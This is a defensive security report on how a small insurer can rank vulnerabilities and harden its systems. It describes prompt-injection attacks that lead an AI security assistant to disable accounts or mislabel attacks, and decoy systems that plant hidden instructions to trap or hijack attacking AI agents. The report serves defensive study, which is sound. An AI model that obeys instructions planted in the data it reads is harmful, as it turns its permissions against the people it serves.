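| Human approval | People contained 32 attacks, compared with 17 for automatic action (Canale) | A typical delay of 28.7 minutes instead of 8.9, and 76 reviews a day instead of 6 |

The filters in Shah's test detected the same instructions when they appeared alone, but not when they were surrounded by timestamps and error messages, which made them look like normal log content. Keyword filters have a similar weakness, since an attacker can word a message to avoid the forbidden phrases.

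Separating data from instructions means labelling outside text as untrusted and telling the model not to obey it. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested this on assistants that analyse programs. Two models proposed a planted unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases without the separation and in 15 with it. Choi and colleagues gave their model a broader warning to verify any claim in a file about the file itself. Both methods cut successful attacks roughly in half, which is useful but would not stop an attacker who can try repeatedly.

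Combining defences helps further. Karanjai and colleagues cut successful attacks by 90.4% with input filtering, stronger instructions and output checks, leaving a success rate of 8.4%. In Pandey and Bhujang's study, the average success rate fell from 26.6% with no defences to 11.8% with the best combination. That average understates the risk because it includes two types of text that almost never worked. An attacker would choose the most effective type, which still succeeded on 33% of labels and 38% of summaries under the same defences.

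If the analyst giving approval reads only the assistant's summary, planted text that misleads the assistant can mislead the analyst too. The approval screen should therefore show the original records and who could have written them, and group records that come from the same source. In Santos-Grueiro's test, three analysis tools reported text planted in one program. A check that counted their reports separately accepted all 32 false claims. When the check grouped related reports, it accepted none of the false claims and kept all 32 true ones.

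### Permissions or filtering

The case for putting permissions first is that they don't depend on recognising an attack. A filter has to cope with every wording an attacker might invent, whereas an assistant without permission to disable accounts can't disable one, whatever it reads. Shah argues on these grounds for agents that can only read logs. Telling an assistant not to act is less reliable than removing its permission to act. When Shah told the models not to carry out any fixes, most stopped running planted commands, but Llama still ran them in 30% of trials.

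However, limiting permissions does little to prevent two of the three harms. A read-only assistant can still describe an attack as an approved test, and it can leak data through any output that outsiders can see. Filtering and separation are therefore still useful, particularly for summaries.

Restricting an assistant's permissions reduces the time it saves. If the insurer's assistant needs approval to isolate a laptop at 3 a.m., an intruder may keep control of it until somebody wakes up. Approvals also take staff time. At five minutes each, 76 reviews a day would take more than six hours of a six-person team's time, although Canale's simulation had far more attacks than a real company of that size would face.

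Canale's results suggest that a restricted assistant can still save a lot of work. In the full system, a fixed policy sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let Gemini 4 close others only when the model reported high confidence. False alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. Across three simulated periods, the model's decisions removed none of the 127 detected attacks from the analysts' queue. In three new periods they removed 4 of 128, so the policy reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. An adaptive attacker failed in all seven cases it tried, but seven failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 35%.

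The ability to close alerts is a permission, though a product's settings may not list it as one. The insurer could let its assistant close low-risk alerts and isolate up to three employee laptops an hour, but require approval before it disables any account. It should also block the assistant from acting on the six analysts' accounts and laptops, since the team would need them to notice and reverse a mistake.

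## Predicting which weaknesses will be attacked first

The insurer's tests will probably find more weaknesses than six people can repair, so the team has to estimate which ones attackers will use first. Known flaws in published software are the easiest to predict, because sensors around the world have recorded millions of attempts to exploit them. An intruder's next step inside a network is harder to predict, because victims rarely publish the full sequence of an attack. The team has only test results and expert forecasts for predicting how attackers' AI capability will grow.

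### The Exploit Prediction Scoring System

A known software flaw normally has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Many organisations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, to decide what to patch. But attackers may ignore a severe flaw, so the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that sensors will detect exploitation of a flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, produces EPSS and publishes new scores daily, free of charge.

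*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes how version 3 worked. For each of 192,035 flaws, the model used 1,477 variables, including the product's vendor, the type of flaw, words in its description, its age, mentions on Twitter and whether exploit code was publicly available. It was also trained on 6.4 million records of exploitation attempts between 2016 and 2022, collected by intrusion detection systems and decoy machines. Attackers had tried to exploit only 12,243 of the flaws, or 6.4%. The model learned which combinations of variables tended to precede such attempts.

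The sensors record attempts, so a high score does not mean that attacks succeed. Most also recognise attacks by known signatures, so they can miss new methods. *FORGE* (2026) notes that EPSS counts published exploit code without checking whether the code works. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that a score does not reflect the insurer's own defences or the damage an attack would do.

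The developers' own figures show a large advantage for EPSS over severity scores. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, an organisation that fixed every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would fix 50.7% of all flaws and cover 74.6% of those exploited in the following 30 days. With EPSS, it could cover about the same share by fixing 6% of all flaws. Version 5 followed on 15 June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives 0.514 for version 4 and 0.633 for version 5 on the same data, using a measure where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

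New flaws are a harder test. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) took 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025 and reconstructed the scores each had 30 days after publication. It assumed a team could examine only the top 5%, or 1,919 flaws. During the next 180 days, CISA added 40 of the 38,368 flaws to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV). EPSS version 4 had put 16 of those 40 in its top 5%, and CVSS had put 5 there. Neither score had put 21 of the 40 in its top 5%.

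For flaws from the first quarter of 2026, EPSS caught 3 of 11 and CVSS caught 4. Eleven cases are too few to show which is better, and the CVSS result also depended on how the researchers broke ties. Most places on the CVSS list went to flaws that scored exactly 9.8, and a different tie-breaking rule could have changed the number CVSS caught to anywhere from 1 to 5.

EPSS therefore seems the better guide, but it will miss many new flaws that matter. A team following its 2025 list would also have had to examine 120 flaws for each one that later entered KEV. Some of the other 119 may have been exploited too, because KEV is far from complete. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) counts 1,513 flaws in KEV and 4,599 in a similar list from the security company VulnCheck.

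EPSS scores can also change quickly. One flaw in Martinuz and Ceravolo's data scored 0.035 a week after publication and 0.638 at 30 days, and entered KEV in March 2026. If the insurer had checked only in the first week, it might have put off the repair.

### Adding up the probability over time

A low monthly score can add up to a substantial risk. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, proposed a metric, LEV, for the probability that sensors have already observed exploitation of a flaw at some point. They divide the time since the flaw's first EPSS score into 30-day windows. If *pᵢ* is the score at the start of window *i*, the chance of no observed exploitation in that window is 1 − *pᵢ*. Multiplying these chances gives the probability of no exploitation in any window, so

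LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − *p₁w₁*)(1 − *p₂w₂*) … (1 − *pₙwₙ*).

The weight *wᵢ* is 1 for a full window. If the last window is incomplete, its weight is its length in days divided by 30. A flaw scored 0.05 in each of twelve full windows has a cumulative probability of 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Mell and Spring give the real example of a WordPress plugin flaw that scored no higher than 0.16 in any of 20 windows but had an LEV of 0.70.

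The formula has "≥" because Mell and Spring consider EPSS scores too low for flaws that attackers have already exploited. EPSS does not use sensor records of past exploitation as an input, and attackers tend to keep using a flaw that has worked. (Version 3 did use a flaw's presence in KEV as an input, so it took some account of past exploitation.) But EPSS scores can also be too high, and the formula repeats that error for each of the twelve months. If the true monthly probability is 0.01 and EPSS keeps giving 0.05, the formula gives 46% for the year, while the true figure is 11%.

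Mell and Spring acknowledge that LEV's margin of error is unknown, because the exploitation data needed to test it is not public. They found that a list of every flaw with an LEV above 0.1 would cover no more than 60% of KEV, so LEV can't replace the catalogue. They suggest giving each flaw in KEV a score of 1 and ranking every other flaw by its EPSS score or its LEV, whichever is higher. This gives a sensible order of work, but the score isn't a probability of either past or future exploitation, because it mixes the two.

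*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) estimates the risk over the coming year as 1 − (1 − *p*)^(365/30), where *p* is today's score. A score of 0.05 gives about 46%, provided the score stays the same all year.

### CISA's Directive 26-04

CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June. It requires US federal agencies to fix dangerous flaws quickly and lets them postpone work on the rest. An agency has to answer four questions about each flaw. Is it in KEV? Can people outside reach the affected system over a public network? Can an attacker reliably automate the attack, from finding a target to exploiting it? Does the attacker gain partial or total control? CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadline for every combination:

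| System and attack | Not in KEV, partial control | Not in KEV, total control | In KEV, partial control | In KEV, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed, not automatable | Next system upgrade | Next system upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not exposed, automatable | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days and investigation |
| Exposed, not automatable | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and investigation |
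| Exposed, automatable | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days and investigation |

"Investigation" means checking whether an attacker has already compromised the system, which a patch would not reveal. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start working to these deadlines, according to Securin's *SSVC Just Got Teeth*. The directive doesn't bind the insurer, but CISA recommends the same approach to other organisations.

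Suppose the insurer's remote-access server has an automatable flaw that gives total control and isn't yet in KEV. The deadline is three days, or 60 days if the team takes the server off the internet. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* confirms that such measures can change the timeline. This helps a small team, which may be able to restrict access to a server in an hour, whereas testing a patch could take a week.

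The table is simple to use only if somebody has already answered its questions. Garrity reports in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that only 45.8% of CVEs had the ratings for automation and control when CISA issued the directive. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells the missing ratings, but any organisation without them has to do the assessment itself.

Securin, also a vendor, objects that the directive rates flaws one at a time while attackers combine them. In its example, an agency could defer fixing a flaw in an exposed web server and another in a Windows login system, but an attacker could use the two together to take over the network. The insurer can reduce this problem by checking each deferred flaw against its attack graph and shortening the deadline if the flaw completes a path to the customer database.

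### An intruder's next step

The graph also helps predict an intruder's next step, because it rules out steps that the insurer's permissions and network do not allow. The team can estimate the probabilities of the remaining steps from published incident reports. Suppose 40 reported intrusions reached an employee's laptop, and in 22 of them the intruder next stole saved passwords. The estimated probability of password theft is 55%, with a 95% interval from about 40% to 69%. That would justify watching for password theft first, though the team would still need to watch for other steps.

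These invented numbers also hide a bias, because companies publish reports only about intrusions they detected, and most older reports describe human intruders. Attackers' goals are probably easier to predict than their methods. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change those goals fundamentally, so the customer database and the claims payments remain likely targets even if the routes to them change.

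### Weaknesses without a CVE number

Few of these methods work for the insurer's username weakness, in which text planted in the username box can make the security assistant disable accounts. The weakness comes from how the insurer connected its logs, a vendor's model and the assistant's permissions, so it is unlikely to get a CVE number. Without one, it has no EPSS score or LEV. It also can't enter KEV, which requires both a CVE number and an available remedy, and no patch will stop a language model from misreading text. Sensors have no signature for a sentence in a username box, so exploitation would leave no record for a scoring model to learn from.

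Some AI weaknesses have CVE numbers, including the leak of scores from Proofpoint's email filter. But a vendor may not consider a model's general tendency to miss altered files a flaw.

The team could still try CISA's table. The username weakness is exposed and automatable, gives partial control and isn't in KEV, so the deadline is 14 days. But the KEV catalogue cannot include this weakness, so even if criminals were exploiting it every day, the deadline would stay at 14 days instead of falling to three.

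OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is designed for weaknesses in AI agents. In version 0.5, from 2025, the assessor starts with a CVSS score, then rates ten features that can make an agent more dangerous, such as acting without approval or using tools, at 0, 0.5 or 1 each. The final score is the average of the CVSS score and the total for the ten features, multiplied by a threat factor.

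Suppose the username weakness has a CVSS score of 7.5, the ten features total 5.5 and the threat factor is 1. The result is (7.5 + 5.5) / 2 = 6.5, which is lower than the CVSS score alone, even though the weakness is dangerous because the assistant can act by itself. Averaging lowers the score whenever the features' total is below the CVSS score. The list of features is still useful for deciding which permissions to remove. But the result measures severity, so the insurer still needs its own estimate of how likely an attack is.

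### Evidence on speed and capability

Attackers now exploit some flaws within days of disclosure. Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, cites figures from the security company Checkmarx that put the median time from disclosure to exploitation at 840 days in 2018 and under two days now. The comparison may exaggerate the change because, if it groups flaws by year of disclosure, the recent figure can't yet include flaws that attackers will first exploit in two or three years. The median also covers only exploited flaws, which are a small minority.

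Even so, defenders are much slower. Heaton, citing Verizon's 2026 breach study, reports that the median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days, and that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. About 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a flaw, which overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in.

Attacks can also move faster after the break-in. Binary Defense's *Attackers Went Agentic First*, citing the security company Mandiant's M-Trends 2026, reports that the median time for a first intruder to hand access to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Binary Defense attributes the change to intruders installing the second group's malware in advance. A defender may therefore have little time between a minor alert and a serious attack, though the figure doesn't measure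 how quickly attackers exploit new flaws.

Tests of AI models show a rapid increase in what an attacker could do. According to Heaton, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack chain in three of ten cases. No earlier model had completed it. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but concluded that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Better exploitation alone matters to the insurer because it makes publicly known flaws more dangerous.

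On 1 December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations that progress in AI had changed their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built, a practice network with no planted flaw. The NCSC advised organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet and to patch within hours. The test is strong evidence of what the models can do, but it can't show how many criminals have access to such models or how often they will use them.

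Official forecasts have so far been right about the direction of change and roughly right about its timing. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the US and UK, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers had since issued patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November, the head of the NCSC warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being found.

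Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026), so the rise had begun before the November warning. Either the evidence took weeks to reach the NCSC, or the two statements refer to different things, since an attacker using AI may log in with a stolen password without exploiting a software flaw.

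Another forecast may have been too cautious. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) expected AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years. By 1 December, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) had reported that attackers had used agentic frameworks against critical infrastructure organisations in the US. The NCSC may have had more damaging attacks in mind. Neither this forecast nor the earlier ones gave a probability or a threshold, so the insurer can use them to justify preparing sooner but not to calculate a risk.

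### Ranking three repairs

When money is limited, a simple way to rank repairs is by the loss each one prevents per dollar. If a repair removes a weakness completely, this is

*V* = *p* × *L* / *c*,

where *p* is the probability of a successful attack in the next year, *L* is the loss it would cause and *c* is the cost of the repair.

Suppose the flaw in the remote-access server has a steady EPSS score of 0.05. The chance that sensors observe exploitation somewhere in the world within a year is about 46%. The insurer needs the chance of a successful attack on its own server, which is much lower. If it guesses that this would happen in 22% of the cases where attackers exploit the flaw anywhere, *p* is 0.46 × 0.22, or about 0.10.

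For the username weakness, the team guesses a 40% chance that somebody tries it within a year and a 50% chance that the attempts succeed, so *p* is 0.20. The third weakness is the model that the email filter and endpoint classifier may share, for which *p* comes from the path probabilities on the graph. With invented figures throughout, the ranking is:

| Weakness | *p* | Loss | Repair cost | *V* | Plausible range of *p* | Resulting range of *V* |
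|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in remote-access server | 0.10 | $2,000,000 | $20,000 | 10 | 0.07–0.13 | 7–13 |
| Planted text makes the assistant disable accounts | 0.20 | $150,000 | $5,000 | 6 | 0.02–0.70 | 0.6–21 |
| Email filter and endpoint classifier share a model | 0.05 | $3,000,000 | $60,000 | 2.5 | 0.01–0.25 | 0.5–12.5 |

The server comes first if the team uses its single best guesses. But the ranges overlap so much that almost any order is possible. For a fixed loss and cost, the average of *V* depends on the average of *p*, which depends on how likely the team considers each value in the range.

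If every value of *p* between 0.02 and 0.70 is equally likely, the average for the username weakness is 0.36. Its *V* rises to 10.8, which moves it ahead of the server. If the team instead treats each doubling as equally likely, *p* is as likely to be between 0.02 and 0.04 as between 0.2 and 0.4. The average is then about 0.19, *V* is 5.7, and the server stays first. The team can't tell from the insurer's data which assumption is right.

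Testing the assumption is probably a better use of time than arguing about it. If the team spends a day trying planted usernames on a copy of the assistant and nearly all of them fail, it can lower the top of the range. If half succeed, the repair clearly comes first. The server flaw doesn't need such a test, because its range is narrow and its *V* is at least 7 throughout.

The order of attack also doesn't matter if the insurer has the $25,000 needed to repair both the server and the assistant, because it should then do both now. It is harder to decide whether to spend $60,000 on replacing one of two products that may share a model. The insurer should first run the same files through both products.

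### Whether the scores hold for AI agents

Early evidence suggests that EPSS's ranking of flaws still holds for attacks by AI agents, although EPSS was trained on years of attacks that people mostly planned. CISA has responded to many incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks, and reports that the frameworks don't change the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target. The NCSC likewise found that none of the weaknesses exploited in the autumn attacks were new.

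However, CISA also reports that the frameworks let attackers target more organisations and try more varied paths. This can increase the insurer's risk without changing any EPSS score. A score gives the chance of observed exploitation anywhere, so a flaw that attackers use against 10,000 companies counts the same as one they use against 100. In the server example, the 22% guess would change. If it rose to 60%, *p* would rise from 0.10 to about 0.28 and the value of the repair from 10 to 28, while the EPSS score stayed at 0.05.

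Agents that try many paths also make it less useful to fix only the highest-scoring flaws. Suppose the insurer has 50 exposed weaknesses, each with an independent 1% chance of letting an intruder in. A person who tries three of them has about a 3% chance of success, while an agent that tries all 50 has about a 39% chance. Repairing the five that look worst reduces the agent's chance only to 36%. If 30 of the weaknesses are on one old server, taking that server off the internet instead reduces the agent's chance to 18%. The numbers are invented and real weaknesses are less uniform, but the example supports the NCSC's advice to reduce exposure as well as patch.

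The scores could also become less accurate because EPSS relies partly on published exploit code and online discussion, which often appear before widespread attacks. An agent that writes its own exploit needs neither, so the score may stay low until sensors detect the attacks. Retraining can correct this, but only afterwards. Version 3 lost some accuracy over two years even before the current rise, and version 5 came out about three months before that rise began.

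The insurer can't check EPSS probabilities directly, because the sensor data behind them isn't public. But it can save its ranked list each month and check where flaws ranked before they were added to KEV. A few surprises are normal, given how many new flaws both scoring systems missed in 2025. If most additions start coming from the bottom half of the list, the team should rely less on the ranking and shorten the deadline for every flaw on an exposed system.

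## Countermeasures put in place before an attack

The insurer can patch its remote-access server, but no patch stops an attacker from altering the next file or writing a more believable message to the security assistant. Defences against those attacks have to keep working after the attacker changes methods. The team can train detectors on the changes it expects attackers to make, restrict an intruder's likely routes as soon as one machine is compromised, plant decoys, and remove systems and permissions that nobody needs. Removal is the least novel of these measures, but it probably helps a company with six security staff the most.

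### Detectors trained against the attacker's reply

A detection model normally learns from past attacks, on the assumption that future ones will resemble them. Attackers break this assumption when they study the model and change what they send. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) therefore treated spam filtering as a game. The spammer gains something from each message that gets through and loses something with each change, such as adding harmless words or replacing a word with a synonym.

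The defender first trains an ordinary filter on mail that nobody has altered to fool it. For each spam message, the defender then works out the cheapest set of changes that would get it past this filter, and assumes the spammer will make them if they cost less than the message would earn. Finally, the defender builds a new filter that allows for these changes. If *x*′ is a message as received, the new filter uses

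P(*x*′ | spam) = Σ P(*x* | spam),

where the sum covers every original message *x* that the spammer would send as *x*′. A message stuffed with harmless words no longer looks innocent if a lot of spam would end up in that form.

In the researchers' spam experiments, the new filter greatly outperformed the ordinary one. But the method assumes that each side knows the other's costs. It also accounts for only one round of adaptation, so a spammer who learns about the new filter can adapt again.

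Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, made the attacker's response part of the training. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a move, and a follower sees it and responds. The defender leads, because attackers can buy and study a finished product. Let *w* be the model's internal values, *X*′ the data after the attacker has altered it, *D* the defender's cost and *A* the attacker's cost. The defender chooses *w* to minimise

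*D*(*w*, *R*(*w*)), where *R*(*w*) is the *X*′ that minimises *A*(*w*, *X*′).

This is a two-level optimisation, because the defender can't evaluate a particular *w* without first solving the attacker's problem for it. To keep the calculation manageable, such methods usually penalise the attacker's changes using a simple measure, such as the squared distance between the original and altered features. This measure leaves out the side effects of altering a real file.

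Suppose the insurer can buy one of two email filters with the same false alarm rate. Attackers can send a harmful document, or they can spend an extra $1,000 per attack to hide the same program in a password-protected archive. A success is worth $10,000 to them. With these invented figures, the filters compare as follows:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents caught | 95% | 85% |
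| Harmful archives caught | 40% | 80% |
| Last year's attacks caught (90% documents, 10% archives) | 89.5% | 84.5% |
| Attacker's expected profit from a document | $500 | $1,500 |
| Attacker's expected profit from an archive | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Attacker's best reply | Archive | Document |
| Attacks caught after that reply | 40% | 85% |

Filter A would do better in a test on last year's attacks, but a buyer who expected attackers to adapt would choose B, because A makes it worthwhile for attackers to switch to archives.

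The choice of filter depends on what the attackers want. If the team assumes they are petty fraudsters who would gain $1,500 from a successful attack, then sending archives would lose them money against filter A. The team therefore expects them to send documents and buys A, counting on it to catch 95% of attacks. But if the attackers actually want the customer database and value a successful attack at $10,000, they will send archives, and A will catch only 40% of attacks.

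Filter B is less sensitive to this mistake. Attackers switch to archives against A once a success is worth about $1,800 to them, but against B only once it is worth more than $20,000. B's detection rate then falls only from 85% to 80%. If no attacker values a success at more than $20,000, A is the better choice only when the team is at least 82% sure that it faces petty attackers. Neither calculation covers an attacker who wants to exhaust the six analysts, because that attacker benefits when the filter flags a message.

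*Predictive Defense Against Evolving Adversaries* (Colbaugh and Glass, 2012) proposes two ways to anticipate attackers. The first combines game theory with machine learning to predict how attackers will change the features a model uses, and trains the defence on those predictions. The second extrapolates from how the defence has changed. If a filter's weight for one warning sign fell from 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.7 over three retrainings, the defender might set it to 0.6 now. Both methods outperformed standard ones on a large security dataset. The second needs no theory of the attacker's goals, but it will fail if a new tool changes the direction of the trend.

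More recent work mostly trains models directly on altered malware. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) reduced the success rate of one leading attack from 90% to 5% in the best case. In most cases, training on a version of an attack that needed less computation also helped against the full version. Adding randomly varied files to the training data did not protect against the strongest attacks, so defenders still have to predict what kinds of changes attackers will make.

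The insurer can't retrain its vendors' models, but it can apply the idea to its own claims-fraud model. Because the claims system automatically pays small claims with low fraud scores, a fraudster's obvious tactic is to split one large false claim into several small ones. The team can split past false claims in the same way, add them to the training data and retrain the model. It should then check that the new model doesn't start flagging honest customers who make several small claims.

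### Hardening triggered by a prediction

Employees use some network routes every day, so a company can't keep them closed, but it may be able to close them for a few hours while an intruder is active. Microsoft's Defender security software offers a version of this called predictive shielding. According to Microsoft's launch announcement, once Defender has contained a compromised asset, it predicts the attacker's next steps from current activity, intelligence about attackers' methods and a map of what the attacker can reach. This often narrows tens of thousands of possible paths to a few. Defender then temporarily restricts the most likely paths.

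Microsoft (2026) describes a ransomware attack on an educational institution with more than 2,000 devices. Microsoft sells Defender, the security software involved, and all the results are its own. The attacker controlled a domain administrator's account and worked from a device that Defender did not manage. On the second day, Defender blocked five compromised accounts, but the attacker had others. On the fifth day, the attacker used Group Policy, a Windows feature for sending settings to many computers, to turn off Defender's protections.

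Defender treated this as a sign that ransomware would follow by the same route and paused new Group Policy settings on the devices the attacker could reach. About ten minutes later, the attacker tried to distribute ransomware through Group Policy but encrypted no devices that way. Microsoft reports that 700 devices applied the pause and that Defender protected about 97% of the devices the attacker tried to encrypt. The attacker encrypted the rest by sending ransomware over the network's file-sharing protocol.

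The failure of the Group Policy route is the best evidence for the prediction, because the pause came before the ransomware. The 97% is weaker evidence, since Defender was also blocking more than a dozen compromised accounts and other entities at the time. A single case chosen by the vendor also can't show how often the system restricts the wrong path. In this attack, ten minutes passed between the warning sign and the ransomware, but an AI agent could carry out both steps within seconds, before a pause had reached every device.

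Mistaken restrictions can be harmful. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365*, an older article about the automatic blocking that predictive shielding extends, reports that Microsoft kept this blocking away from key systems because a wrong decision could disrupt a company as badly as an attack. Microsoft says responders can't switch off the servers that handle logins without risking the whole business. Microsoft's documentation labels predictive shielding a preview, so a buyer should test it before relying on it.

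Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends on how likely the alert is to be real and how likely an intruder is to use the path being closed. Suppose one in ten serious alerts on a claims handler's laptop is a real intrusion, closing a path for four hours costs $2,000 in lost work, and an intruder who used the path would cause a $500,000 loss. If a real intruder has a 30% chance of taking the path, closing it saves an average of 0.1 × 0.3 × $500,000 = $15,000. If the chance is 1%, closing it saves an average of only $500, which is less than it costs. If only one alert in 100 is real, closing even the likelier path saves an average of $1,500, which is also less than the cost.

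The insurer can prepare a few such restrictions from its own attack graph without buying a forecasting product. For example, an intruder who compromises an analyst's laptop may be able to give orders to the security assistant. The team can suspend the assistant's power to isolate machines and disable accounts whenever there is a serious alert on any analyst's laptop. It should test this restriction beforehand, since analysts would also lose those tools.

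### Decoys and traps for AI agents

A decoy is a fake account, file, credential or system that no legitimate user needs, so any use of it is a warning. Security researchers call a decoy machine or service a honeypot. Defenders have an extra option against AI agents, because an agent reads what a decoy returns and may act on it.

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) of Palisade Research used prompt injections to look for AI agents among ordinary attackers. They set up decoy remote-login servers at ten internet addresses and planted the injections in the welcome message, the output of common commands and some files. A typical injection asked the reader to run an odd command before continuing. A conventional attack program can't understand the request, and a person needs several seconds to read and answer it. In preliminary tests, agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o typically replied within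 1.7 seconds.

In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts, of which eight came from possible AI agents. One of the eight obeyed an injection and had a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another obeyed but often took more than ten seconds, which suggests a person was responding. The trial took place around the end of 2024, so the count is a poor guide to attacks today. The count could also have missed agents at the time, since an agent that ignored the injections would look like an ordinary program.

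A defender can also use prompt injections to sabotage an agent. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that places easy targets, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins, beside real services. When an agent breaks into a decoy, Mantis adds hidden instructions to the decoy's reply. Because Mantis waits for the break-in, it avoids interfering with innocent visitors, and its instructions reach the agent when the agent is already committed to that line of attack.

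The instructions can send the agent into a *tarpit*, a fake file system with endless folders. A human attacker would soon notice that something was wrong, but the tested agents kept exploring. A more aggressive option is to trick the agent into opening a connection that gives the defender control of the attacker's computer.

Pasquini and colleagues tested three agent programs on three practice machines, running each combination ten times. Without Mantis, the agents succeeded in six to ten of the ten runs for each combination. With it, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, and the sabotage worked about 95% of the time. The practice machines were deliberately very easy to break into, which made it harder for a decoy to attract the agent before it attacked the real target. Mantis sometimes failed because an agent made a mistake while attacking a decoy website, gave up and moved on to the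 real vulnerable service.

Besides using injections, defenders can trap an agent with text that exploits weaknesses in how language models work, including biases, limited memory and the way models break text into pieces. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) placed such text in files and other assets. The *cloak* steers an agent away from sensitive data, the *honey* is a planted token that exposes an agent, and the *trap* stalls or crashes it. The researchers' tool has six strategies and 15 techniques for producing the text.

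*Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports that the defence protected all 11 practice machines on which it was tested, and that most of the techniques needed no prompt injection. Not relying on injections is an advantage because, as *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes, developers increasingly train models and build agent software to resist them. However, Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the attacking agents in these studies had no explicit method for recognising a decoy.

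### Tests against stronger agents

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu et al., 2026) tested a decoy system against Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX. ARTEX is an open-source framework for carrying out attacks with AI agents. It was released in July 2026, and criminals and spies were using it by late August.

Before an attack, language-model agents read a web application's source code, plan fake pages and fake credentials, and list the places an attacker is likely to probe. During the attack, a program with fixed rules monitors each visitor. If a visitor uses a fake credential, opens a fake page or sends attack code to one of the listed places, the program sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. The attacker can then break into the copy without touching the real system.

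The number of real applications that the attackers compromised fell sharply:

| Attacker and test | Without decoys | With decoys and an isolated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks used to design the defence | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

The last row is the fairest test, because nobody had adjusted the defence to those tasks. ARTEX's exploits often still worked, but on the copy, which it broke into in 26 of the 60 tasks in the two ARTEX tests. In a typical run, the program identified ARTEX within half a minute, after five or six requests. There were no compromises in 51 valid runs, but the true compromise rate could still be as high as about 7%.

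The decoys also made ARTEX's reports misleading. Across these tests and a more elaborate version of the defence, ARTEX presented a fake secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs. In five of those runs, the same report correctly identified another item as a decoy, so spotting one decoy evidently didn't make the agent distrust everything else it had found.

The system has an important weakness: on a real website, an attacker who changed address could return as a new visitor and reach the real application until caught again. The tests did not cover this because they gave each attacker a single fixed identity. Roh and colleagues also did not compare their system with one that simply blocked visitors on the same warning signs, so part of the benefit may come from early detection, which would not need a copy of the application.

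Ghifiardi (2026) made a related comparison in *Optional Traps*, with a much smaller model. The target had a debugging page that leaked a real access key. In 20 runs with the leak, the agent stole the protected records every time. When Ghifiardi closed the page, the agent failed in all 20 runs. When Ghifiardi instead replaced the real key with a fake one that raised an alarm, the agent again failed in all 20, and the system identified it and cut it off in 19 of them. Removing the weakness therefore accounted for all the measurable prevention, and the decoy added detection. However, zero successes in 20 runs is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%.

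In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi left the real key in place and put decoys elsewhere. The agent ignored the decoys, found the key and reached the records in six requests. Roh and colleagues cite a similar result for AgentTrap, a system that puts decoys beside a real weakness that stays open. AgentTrap lowered the attack success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%. Another system, AgentSnare, builds fake hosts during the attack, and its developers reported no real break-ins on 15 tasks, even with three attempts at each.

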